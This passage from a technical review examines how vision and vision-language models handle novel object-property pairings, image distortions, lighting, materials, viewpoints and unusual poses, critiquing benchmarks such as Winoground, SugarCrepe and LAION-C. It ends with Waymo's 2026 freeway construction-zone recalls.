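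CLIP can do well in training without learning to bind properties to objects. Given an image of a red cube and a blue ball, it has to pick out the right caption from a batch in which the others mostly describe things like dogs, kitchens and cars, so detecting the image's contents is enough. It would need to match the colors to the objects only if the batch also included a caption about a blue cube and a red ball, which is very unlikely. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, found a related effect when they searched a million video frames with CLIP-style models. Shuffling the words of a query changed the results less than cutting the query down to its nouns or keywords.

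### Winoground and its scoring

The best-known binding test, *Winoground*, dates from 2022. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions made of the same words, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people". A model scores all four combinations, and there are three ways to pass:

- Text: each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption.
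- Image: each caption scores higher with its own photograph than with the other photograph.
- Group: both of the above.

Random scores would pass Text and Image each 25% of the time. They would pass Group one time in six, because the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four scores, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

In Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, five CLIP and SigLIP models scored only 7–12% on Group. This is worse than random, so it looks as if the models get binding backwards. Much of it comes from the scoring, as this invented example shows:

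| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Photograph B | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Each photograph scores higher with its own caption, and the scores for the correct pairs add up to 0.64, against 0.61 for the swapped pairs. The item still fails, because caption A scores higher with photograph B. Photograph B fits the shared words better, perhaps because it shows the leaves more clearly. Anudeep and Poddar found that 60–64% of the Image failures were of this kind.

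They then removed the offset by subtracting from each photograph's vector the part that points along the average of the two caption vectors. This cannot change which caption a photograph favours. That choice depends on the difference between the captions, and for vectors C₀ and C₁ of equal length, the average and the difference are perpendicular:

(C₀ + C₁) · (C₀ − C₁) = |C₀|² − |C₁|² = 0

After the correction, the Group score always equals the original Text score, which was 28–37% for the five models. The correction leaves the encoders unchanged and needs both captions in advance, so it is a way to diagnose errors rather than a better search method. It shows that these models were slightly better than random at choosing between two captions with the same words.

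An encoder that ignores binding should score close to zero on Group. If it scores one caption even slightly higher overall, it will choose that caption for both photographs and fail. A score below one in six is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the wrong pairing.

### Tests that a reader could pass blindfolded

*ARO* (2023) and *SugarCrepe* (2023) instead pair each image with a correct caption and an altered one. In ARO's tens of thousands of items, the altered caption swaps a relation or the properties of two objects. ARO's results helped establish the view that CLIP treats a caption as a "bag of words". In *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large CLIP model chose the correct caption for 54% of ARO's relation items and 62% of its property items, where guessing gives 50%.

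Many of ARO's altered captions read oddly, so a program that knows English could reject some of them without the picture. SugarCrepe uses more fluent alternatives to fix this. But in one group of SugarCrepe items, the wrong caption is the right one with an object or property added, so it is nearly always longer. Anudeep and Poddar showed that always choosing the shorter caption gets about 99% of these items right. The same rule gets only 51–52% on the items that swap two objects or two properties, which test binding.

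This flaw can make a method look better than it is. When Song and colleagues added a simple word-to-region matching score to CLIP's own score, the overall result on SugarCrepe rose by 1.8 points. On only the items whose two captions had the same length, the combination did 0.7 points worse than plain CLIP.

Another weakness of Winoground is that the two pictures of an item usually differ in much more than the relation under test, because each was picked from a photo library to fit its caption. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) used an image generator to change one thing at a time in 80 realistic scenes, and a person checked every result. On average, 8% of the pixels differ between the two pictures, compared with about 97% in Winoground. The best of the 22 encoders tested scored 13.9% on Group.

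Delisle and Perona's most informative comparison is between two kinds of edit to the same scenes. When the edit changed the colour of one object, such as a tin from red to blue, the encoders scored 17–52%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders scored below 6%. The encoders evidently represent which colours are in the picture much better than which object has them. They also argue that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours, but an encoder that ignored which object has which colour would also score close to zero.

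The exception was DreamLIP, which scored 18.6% on swapped colours. Its developers trained it with long, detailed descriptions of each image instead of short web captions. This suggests part of the problem lies in the captions and not in the encoder's design, although the evidence comes from one model.

The models have the same weakness with relations between objects. The *What's Up* test uses pictures of two objects in controlled positions. Delisle and Perona report that a small CLIP model recognised "on" 92% of the time but "under" only 22%, so it mostly chose "on" regardless of the picture. In Song and colleagues' test, a larger CLIP model got both pictures right in only 4 of 410 pairs.

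### The image side knows more than the match reveals

A model can fail to match a picture with its caption because the picture's vector doesn't encode which property belongs to which object, because the caption's vector doesn't, or because the two encode it differently. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) separated these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using computer-generated scenes of two objects. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50–56% of the time.

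They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone, one for each kind of object. The probe for cubes, for example, had to name the cube's colour whatever the colour of the other object. Accuracy was 95–99% on pairings of object and property that were missing from the probe's training set. Probes on the caption vectors reached 99–100%. As a control, the researchers trained an encoder to report which properties were present without saying which object had them. Image probes on this encoder reached only 66%, so the earlier probes weren't just exploiting the size of the vectors.

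So the information was there on both sides, but in different directions. The researchers could largely repair the match with a single table of weights A, which changes the score from I · C to

I · (A C)

where I is the image vector and C the caption vector. They trained A on correct captions and swapped ones, and left CLIP itself unchanged. Accuracy on the three sets of scenes rose from 50–58% to 94–97%.

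The evidence for photographs is weaker. The same method raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%, and on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%. But the researchers made the training captions for this version by shuffling nouns and adjectives, much as ARO does, so the new weights could partly have learned to give low scores to captions that read oddly. The method also made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects.

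The image probes' accuracy also fell in crowded scenes, from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Anudeep and Poddar trained a small network on CLIP's image and caption vectors for SugarCrepe photographs, but it did no better than chance on swapped captions. They used at most 3,000 pairs, which may have been too few. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions using CLIP's separate codes for patches of the image instead of a single summary vector. It chose the right captions for 47% of Winoground items, compared with 28% for the CLIP model it builds on. The patch codes therefore seem to preserve binding information better than the summary vector does, though LLaVA's language model may account for some of the gain.

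### Joint and separate accuracy

Models also do worse as captions get longer and mention more things. Many researchers attribute this to the difficulty of combining facts. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much of the loss comes from that difficulty. They used detailed human annotations of 5,000 photographs to build captions such as "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling."

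A caption with N facts gets N altered versions, each with one fact wrong, such as a chair in place of the sofa. The model passes the joint test if the true caption scores higher than all of them. For the separate test, the researchers split the caption into N short statements, and pair "There is a sofa in the image" with "There is a chair in the image", and so on. The model passes only if it gets every pair right. The cost of combining is

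gap = separate accuracy − joint accuracy

A model that gets each of a caption's six facts right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The table gives the gap in percentage points for four of the seven models.

| Facts in the caption | OpenCLIP | SigLIP 2 | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | CE-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and properties | 2.4 | 12.7 | 11.9 | −20.3 |
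| Objects and relations | 17.6 | 8.6 | 7.3 | −5.0 |
| Objects, properties and relations | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5.3 | −5.7 |

Most models do worse when they have to combine facts, though how much worse varies a lot. CE-CLIP, which was trained on deliberately altered captions, does better on whole captions than on the separate statements, but it still gets worse as captions grow longer.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues paired each true caption with four wrong ones that altered only one kind of fact at a time, then estimated how much each extra fact in a caption changed accuracy. Each additional property lowered accuracy on properties by 2.4 to 4.1 points, and extra objects usually lowered accuracy on objects. Extra facts of a different kind often raised accuracy. For instance, properties tended to be easier to check when the caption mentioned more objects, presumably because the objects help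 to locate them.

These results are weaker evidence about binding than the researchers' term "attribute binding" suggests. The researchers chose each replacement from things not mentioned in that photograph's annotations. If nothing in the picture is white, a model can reject "a white sofa" without knowing which object is brown. The study shows that the models miss individual facts in long captions, and that difficulty combining facts is only part of the reason. A version that replaced "brown" with the colour of another object in the same room would test binding.

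### Many things of the same kind

General models that answer questions about pictures don't have to compress a scene into one vector, but they still make binding errors when similar objects are close together. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 pictures with rows of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars or umbrellas in different colours. They asked 9,580 questions like "What color is the leftmost car?" and checked whether each wrong answer was true of another object in the row.

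| Model | Correct | Answer true of another object in the row |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 54.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |

Stronger models made far fewer of these errors. About 80% of the errors came from the object right next to the target, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that neighbouring objects compete. But most of the rows have only three objects, so when the target is in the middle, both of the other objects are next to it. If the models picked a wrong object at random, about 60% of the errors would still come from a neighbour. Competition between neighbours is therefore plausible, but its effect would be only the difference between about 60% and 80%.

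Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, used much more crowded scenes, with an average of 48 other objects of the same kind as the target. A question may need a description such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white" to pick out one object. On real photographs, six people who had not worked on the test averaged 89.3%. The best model, GPT-5 at medium effort, reached 52.8%, and always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. Two Gemini 3 models got 45–47% at a low effort setting. The researchers could not explain why these two models did much better on the synthetic pictures (72–73%).

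Only part of this gap is due to binding. Marking the target in the picture, so that a model no longer had to find it from the description, raised accuracy by about 15 points on average. Cropping the picture around the target raised the average of 13 open models from 39.5% to about 48%. The same models averaged 76% on three ordinary tests, so neither trouble finding the object nor trouble seeing its details explains the whole gap.

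### Looking at one object at a time

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked inside such models for the cause. The task was to find a green T among green Ls and red Ts. They first showed the model Qwen2.5-VL single coloured letters or shapes and compared its codes for them. If the model had a separate code for every combination, its code for a green T would be no more similar to its code for a green L than to its code for a red L. If it reused one code for green and another for T, objects that share one property would have moderately similar codes. The measured similarities fit reused codes better than separate ones (correlations of 0.93 and 0.63).

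When the model searched for its target, its attention (the mechanism that weights some parts of the input more than others) went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a property with the target. Reusable codes let a model handle a green T that it has never seen, but they also make a green L and a red T look partly like the target when all three are in the picture. Haputhanthri and colleagues point to a theory that human vision faces the same interference, and that people avoid it by attending to one object after another.

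Molmo's developers trained the open model to write the coordinates of each object before giving a count. Nobody trained its attention directly, but the attention moved from object to object in step with the coordinates. To check that the attention causes the coordinates, researchers copied the attention pattern for a later object into an earlier step. The model then wrote the later object's position and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they copied an earlier object's pattern into a later step, the model did not start counting again from that object, so it evidently keeps track of which objects it has already counted. A small group of components in the nineteenth layer controls this search.

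The researchers then trained three other models to point in this way, which eliminated the models' binding errors on counting and search. The models also did better on scenes unlike those in their training. This shows directly that binding errors of this kind are not a fixed limit of such networks. It fits the results of Ullman and colleagues, whose network handled new pairings after an instruction directed it to one person at a time. However, pointing takes longer with every extra object, and the training tasks were simple, such as counting and finding shapes.

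### How the strongest models do

The tests above mostly use CLIP-style encoders, or general models from 2025 and the first half of 2026. None of the binding tests includes GPT-6 Astra or later flagship models, so their scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

Researchers have tested newer models on spatial relations, a task close to binding because the model must track which object is on which side. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) has 500 questions about 20 scenes, divided into six types. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports accuracy for each relation, with more than 300 questions each for "left of" and "right of". *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) covers a wide range of spatial tasks and reports how well people do on them.

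| Source | Task | Model | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Perona | Matching two near-identical pictures to two captions (200 items) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | Best encoder on the full set: 13.9% |
| Mundra and colleagues | Properties of one object among dozens, real photographs | GPT-5, medium effort | 52.8% | People: 89.3% |
| *SpatialChain* | "Left of" | Claude 4.6 | 76% | Same model, "in front of": 93% |
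| *Show, Don't Tell* | Mixed spatial tasks | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | People: 87.8 |
| *Ropedia Xperience 2* | Relative position | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 92.8% | GPT-4o: 77.1% |

GPT-6 Astra scored high on relative position, but these questions no longer separate the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 91.6%, a difference of one answer out of about 83. GPT-6 Astra scored only 27.4% on questions about distance, and its total of 71.8% was slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%.

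The encoders were scored by comparing vectors, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its 42.5% by choosing between two options at a time. Delisle and Perona asked every question twice, reversing the order the second time, because some models favoured one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, chose the correct picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second. It scored 12.0% overall, so being able to compare options directly is not enough to solve the task.

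These tests measure whether a model connects properties and positions to the right objects, but unlike in the test by Wiedemer and colleagues, nobody checked whether the combinations were missing from its training data. To test both, researchers would need to search a flagship model's training set for the pairings, but the companies that build these models keep those sets private.

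## New lighting, materials, viewpoints and distortions

A scene can also be unfamiliar because something known looks different, such as a chair under an orange lamp, seen from the top of a ladder, or in a photograph full of digital glitches. To recognise the chair, a viewer needs a concept of "chair" that tolerates the change, or at least some cue that the change leaves intact.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) recount in *LAION-C* that in 2018 people vastly outperformed networks on distorted photographs. Researchers then measured progress mainly with ImageNet-C, a test from 2019. Its developers took labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five strengths. Models at the time were usually trained on clean ImageNet photographs, so a high score meant that they could handle kinds of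 damage they had not been trained on.

### Blur is common on the web

Models trained on web images do so well on ImageNet-C that the test barely distinguishes between them any more. But many photographs on the web are blurred, grainy or compressed. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found pictures with similar damage. Earlier work had found the same overlap between web images and tests that change an image's style.

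A blurred accordion has a new appearance for a network trained only on clean photographs, but for one trained on thousands of blurred photographs it is at most a new combination of two known things. The rise in scores since 2018 therefore can't show how much of the progress came from better generalisation and how much from training on distorted images.

### Six distortions that the web rarely contains

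Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. They merged 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and fruit, and chose 273 photographs for each class. They then applied six artificial distortions at five strengths, producing about 131,000 pictures. They tested 58 vision models on these, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000.

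Nineteen people did the same task in a darkened laboratory, for 11,400 trials in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for doing well. Guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. For each distortion, the last column gives the highest score among the 18 models the paper lists.

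| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a patch of another photograph of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and misaligns the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, slanted strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
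| Stickers | Scatters 100 to 1,200 small squares from other photographs over it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of a 14 × 14 grid of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

The best model and the best person scored within five points of each other on the first three distortions, and the best model led by 18 to 41 points on the other three. Averaged over all six, an older standard network trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, the average person 47.0% and the best model 67.5%. The progress since 2018 is therefore not only due to models having seen the test distortions before.

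It is harder to establish how new the distortions were. Li and colleagues compared the statistics of image features in LAION with those in each test, and found a distance of about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The larger distance for LAION-C supports their claim, but people post photo mosaics and collages online, so newness is a matter of degree. The human figures are also rough, because each person apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on any distortion was the best of about six.

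Li and colleagues also fine-tuned one large model on 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the distorted pictures evidently still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. Since training on a distortion can raise accuracy this much, exposure to blur and compression plausibly explains a good part of the earlier gains on ImageNet-C.

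### How models can beat people on covered objects

The stickers and shapes hide more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues offer two explanations for why models still do so well. Some models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which may have prepared them for gaps. These include the EVA family, which did best on both distortions. Models may also use the background that remains visible. For example, a strip of sea and sky between the stickers makes "boat" a good answer even when the boat is completely hidden.

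The second explanation matters more for the question of concepts, because it describes a shortcut. Li and colleagues think it is likely but did not test it, which they could have done, for example, by putting the objects in front of misleading backgrounds.

Background cues explain less of the checkerboard result, because the checkerboard doesn't cover anything. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers can process the light and dark squares separately because they work patch by patch. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large convolutional network also beat the best person, scoring 77.4%. People may be bad at ignoring abrupt changes in brightness.

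### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Researchers measure this with *error consistency*, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often chance would make them agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly.

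| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 8 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. The score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict, and a negative score means they overlap less than that.

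Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap, if it answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, the model behaves as if it copied half of the person's answers.

This reading fails when the accuracies differ. Suppose the model gets 95 pictures right, and its five mistakes are all on pictures that the person also got wrong. No greater overlap is possible, but κ is only (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.35. A model that makes no mistakes always scores 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) calculated that the highest consistency any model could reach on a widely used set of human data is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. The limit falls towards 0 as accuracy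 approaches 100%.

On LAION-C, the models' error consistency (κ) with people ranged from about 0 to 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. This is probably right, but the scores don't show how much the models' errors differ from people's. The best model was right 67.5% of the time and people 47.0%, and this gap in accuracy alone limits κ to about 0.6.

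There may also be an error in the opposite direction, which would make 0.45 an overestimate of the real resemblance. Their description suggests that they calculated one score over mild and severe distortions together. If two observers each get 90% of the mild pictures and 10% of the severe ones right, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they score 0.64 over the whole set just because both find the same half easy. Because only one person saw each picture, the study doesn't show how well two people would have agreed.

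Klein and colleagues also recalculated the results of a 2021 comparison between people and 52 networks, adding margins of error. With 400 pictures, the 95% interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in that comparison. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so claims that one network is slightly more human-like than another are mostly unsupported. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

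### Grading distortions by human difficulty

Blur and noise have no common unit, so "strength 3" can be easy for one distortion and impossible for another. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put 14 kinds of distortion on one scale based on how hard people find them. They used the human data from the 2021 comparison, in which four people saw each level of each distortion, and tested 31 models.

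They first convert an accuracy a into its *logit*, ln(a / (1 − a)), because most accuracies on clean pictures crowd near 100%. The difficulty of a distortion is then

(average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on clean pictures) / (spread of the logits on clean pictures)

For clean pictures, the average logit was about 2.14 (just under 90% correct), with a standard deviation of about 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 70% has a logit of 0.85, so its difficulty is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −4.6. A statistical grouping of all these scores produced four levels, called close to clean, mild, severe, and extreme. People were only guessing at the extreme level, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the comparison with models.

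Difficulty predicted the pattern of people's mistakes much better than the kind of distortion did. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and even give the same wrong answers, presumably because a slightly damaged picture can look like one specific other thing. Their mistakes varied more from person to person when the distortion was severe.

The researchers divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people, so a model that agrees with people as much as they agree with each other would score 1. They measured agreement using both error consistency and how often two observers choose the same wrong class. No model came near 1 on the combined score, although several came close on the choice of wrong class under mild distortion.

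Models trained on images with captions, mostly versions of CLIP, came closest to people under both mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did under mild distortion, but less under severe distortion. Averaging over all distortion strengths, as earlier studies did, would hide this reversal. Under severe blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

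The models learned from very different data, so differences in their results can't confidently be credited to captions or network design. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from the web. Xu and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of design from those of training. The study also includes none of the strongest models of 2026. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the ceiling describes what people do at a glance.

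### Rendered rooms with new light, materials and camera heights

In everyday life, the light, the material or the viewpoint changes, unlike the stickers and glitches that are convenient for experiments. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) controlled these everyday changes one at a time in *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*. They rebuilt 1,288 real indoor scenes as 3D models, with 13 categories of object, and rendered them in many versions.

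For each kind of change, the researchers made five separate groups, or *domains*. For materials, they divided 250 kinds of wood, fabric, tile and metal into five sets of 50, one for each domain. Lighting domains differed in outdoor light and lamp colour, and viewpoint domains differed in camera height. They used one domain of each kind only for testing and took the training pictures from one to four of the others.

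The number of training pictures stayed the same throughout. For viewpoints, a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet was trained on either 15,000 pictures from one domain or 3,750 from each of four. Madan and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of toy objects on a turntable, using image editing to imitate new materials and lighting.

| What is new in the test | Rendered rooms, 1 domain | Rendered rooms, 4 domains | Turntable photographs, 1 domain | Turntable photographs, 4 domains |
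|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Material | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Viewpoint | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

More varied training helped in every case without more images, much as a wider range of pairings had helped networks with withheld combinations of category and viewpoint. New viewpoints remained the hardest, probably because a new camera height shows different surfaces, whereas a new lamp changes the brightness of surfaces the network has already seen from that side.

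The gains were also quite specific to the kind of variety in the training pictures. When tested on new materials, networks trained on varied lighting usually did at least 10 points worse than networks trained on varied materials, and the other mismatches gave similar results. Rotating, cropping and recolouring the training pictures did not make up for the missing variety, and neither did repainting them in different styles. A network with a general concept of "chair" should have transferred more of what it learned about one kind of change to another. These networks seem to have learned separately which differences to ignore for each kind of change.

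Madan and colleagues did not test any people on these images. The word "human" in their title refers to the training pictures, which imitate how a person sees a few rooms in many different conditions. They state at the start that biological vision generalises effortlessly across such changes, but people also lost some accuracy in the experiments with faces, textures and unfamiliar objects. The score of 0.73 on new viewpoints can't be compared with human performance without a human score for the same pictures.

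### Help from the rest of the room

Madan and colleagues also built a network that takes the object and the whole room as separate inputs and combines them. After training on four domains, it reached 0.98 on new lighting, 0.94 on new materials and 0.83 on new viewpoints. Heavily blurring the room while keeping the object sharp lowered these scores to 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76, so the room does help.

The paper's comparison of an ordinary ResNet with and without the room is less convincing. It reports that adding the room raised the network's score on new materials from 0.64 to 0.83 when both versions trained on four domains, but 0.64 is the ResNet's score after one domain. The paper gives its score after four domains as 0.89 without the room, so the room may not have helped that network with materials at all.

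Finally, they trained networks from scratch on only the rendered rooms and tested them on 350 real photographs. Their own network scored 0.69, and the best network without varied training and context scored 0.51. But the photographs come from the same collection of rooms the researchers had rebuilt, so the training may have included some of the same layouts. The rooms were also ordinary, so the experiment did not test whether context would mislead a network about an object in an unusual place, such as a chair in a bathtub.

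### Objects in unusual poses

Tipping an object over can completely change its outline. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of images were already fairly robust to this, but that standard ways of altering training images gave no easy fix. The study did not test people.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 everyday objects without a background, either upright or rotated at random. Viewers chose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet, a strong older network, had rated likely, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further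 processing. All participants then repeated the task without a time limit.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

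About half of the rotated pictures were ones that EfficientNet had got wrong, which puts other networks at a disadvantage. But on the rest, the best of the five networks got only 82% right, while people with unlimited time were almost perfect.

People needed time to do this. With no time limit they took two seconds on average, and with a limit of 40 milliseconds they were about as inaccurate as the networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to collect more evidence, or to send signals back and forth between its visual areas. The five networks process each picture in one pass, so they can't use extra time.

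At 40 milliseconds, people and networks were equally accurate but made different mistakes. On pictures that had fooled EfficientNet, the other networks averaged 54.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% on the rest, while people did about equally well on both. The networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, but most people recognised the overall structure. People struggled with a jellyfish, which they could have mistaken for a lampshade, but the networks identified it correctly, probably from the pattern on its body. The error scores are noisy because they come from few pictures, as Klein and colleagues warn, but the networks' errors overlapped significantly more with each other's than with people's.

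Gemini's result shows that neural networks can overcome the difficulty of unusual poses. Gemini may compare the picture with both names before answering, as people can, or it may have been trained on more suitable data, but its developer has not published the training data. Naming an object is easier than understanding a viewpoint, though. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to recognise a place they had been shown before. When only the place's appearance changed, Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, was right 90% of the time, compared with 100% for people. When the viewpoint turned by 45 degrees or more, the model scored 19%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, compared with 82% for people. All sixteen models did significantly worse than people on the turned views, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which newer models have since succeeded.

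*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found a similar limit for single objects. Nine open models could tell whether an object had rotated 84.2% of the time, but they scored 37–39% when judging roughly how far. Guessing gives 33.3%, and people score around 90%. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern. A model can therefore recognise a chair from many angles without representing the angle well enough to predict what the chair looks like from the other side.

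### Right answers from different cues

Several results indicate that a model can be robust to new appearances without having human-like concepts, although such robustness is often taken as evidence of them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four models that resist tiny pixel changes calculated to fool them, using pictures that people had sorted into two categories. Even where the participants were unanimous, the models agreed with them on only 45.3–54.5% of the pictures, which is chance level. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that accuracy on silhouettes and agreement with people's most common answer do not rise together. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, describes models that still gave the correct label with full confidence when pictures were so altered that people could hardly recognise them, though only five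 people took part.

None of this proves that the models' concepts are worse. A model that is more accurate than people must use information that people miss, so it will succeed and fail on some different images. It matters more whether the model's cues belong to the object. The pattern on a jellyfish stays with the jellyfish in any scene, so a network that relies on it has learned something reusable, even if a person who glimpses the picture does not notice the pattern. The strip of sea beside a boat is not reusable in the same way, because it does not move with the boat.

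Neither accuracy nor error consistency can show whether a model relies on an object's visible fragments or on the background, but a small change to LAION-C could. Researchers could cut out the objects, place each one in front of a background typical of another class, and then add the stickers. A model that still beat people would be recognising the object from its visible fragments. If its lead disappeared, most of that lead had come from the background.

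## Driverless cars in unfamiliar scenes

A car's vision system can encounter all four kinds of novelty on the road, and its mistakes can hurt people. Companies that run automated cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. They must also file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if the fix is only a software update. These crash reports and recall filings describe failures outside the laboratory in some detail, though they were not written to study generalisation.

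Most of them concern two systems. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its taxis had entered freeway construction zones 13 times. In Phoenix, one taxi on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger on one ride that month said that there were construction signs, lights and police ahead and that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

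Waymo said its software caused the Bay Area entries by failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Its cars had presumably met cones and closure signs many times on city streets. But a row of cones across a fast freeway may have been a new arrangement for them, since the company began freeway service only in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

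Waymo took its taxis off the freeways and updated the software in June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. These changes addressed both causes, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

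Two of the November events are well documented. On 5 November, three taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a taxi in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers testing as well as passenger service, and lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It does not affect city streets.

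Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in other states too, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. As of 30 November, it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the taxis off freeways in the meantime.

The entries tend to come in clusters, probably because the taxis share the same software. A closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers differ from one another. The 13 entries in spring may therefore represent only a few distinct scenes.

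### Hazards that the car had detected

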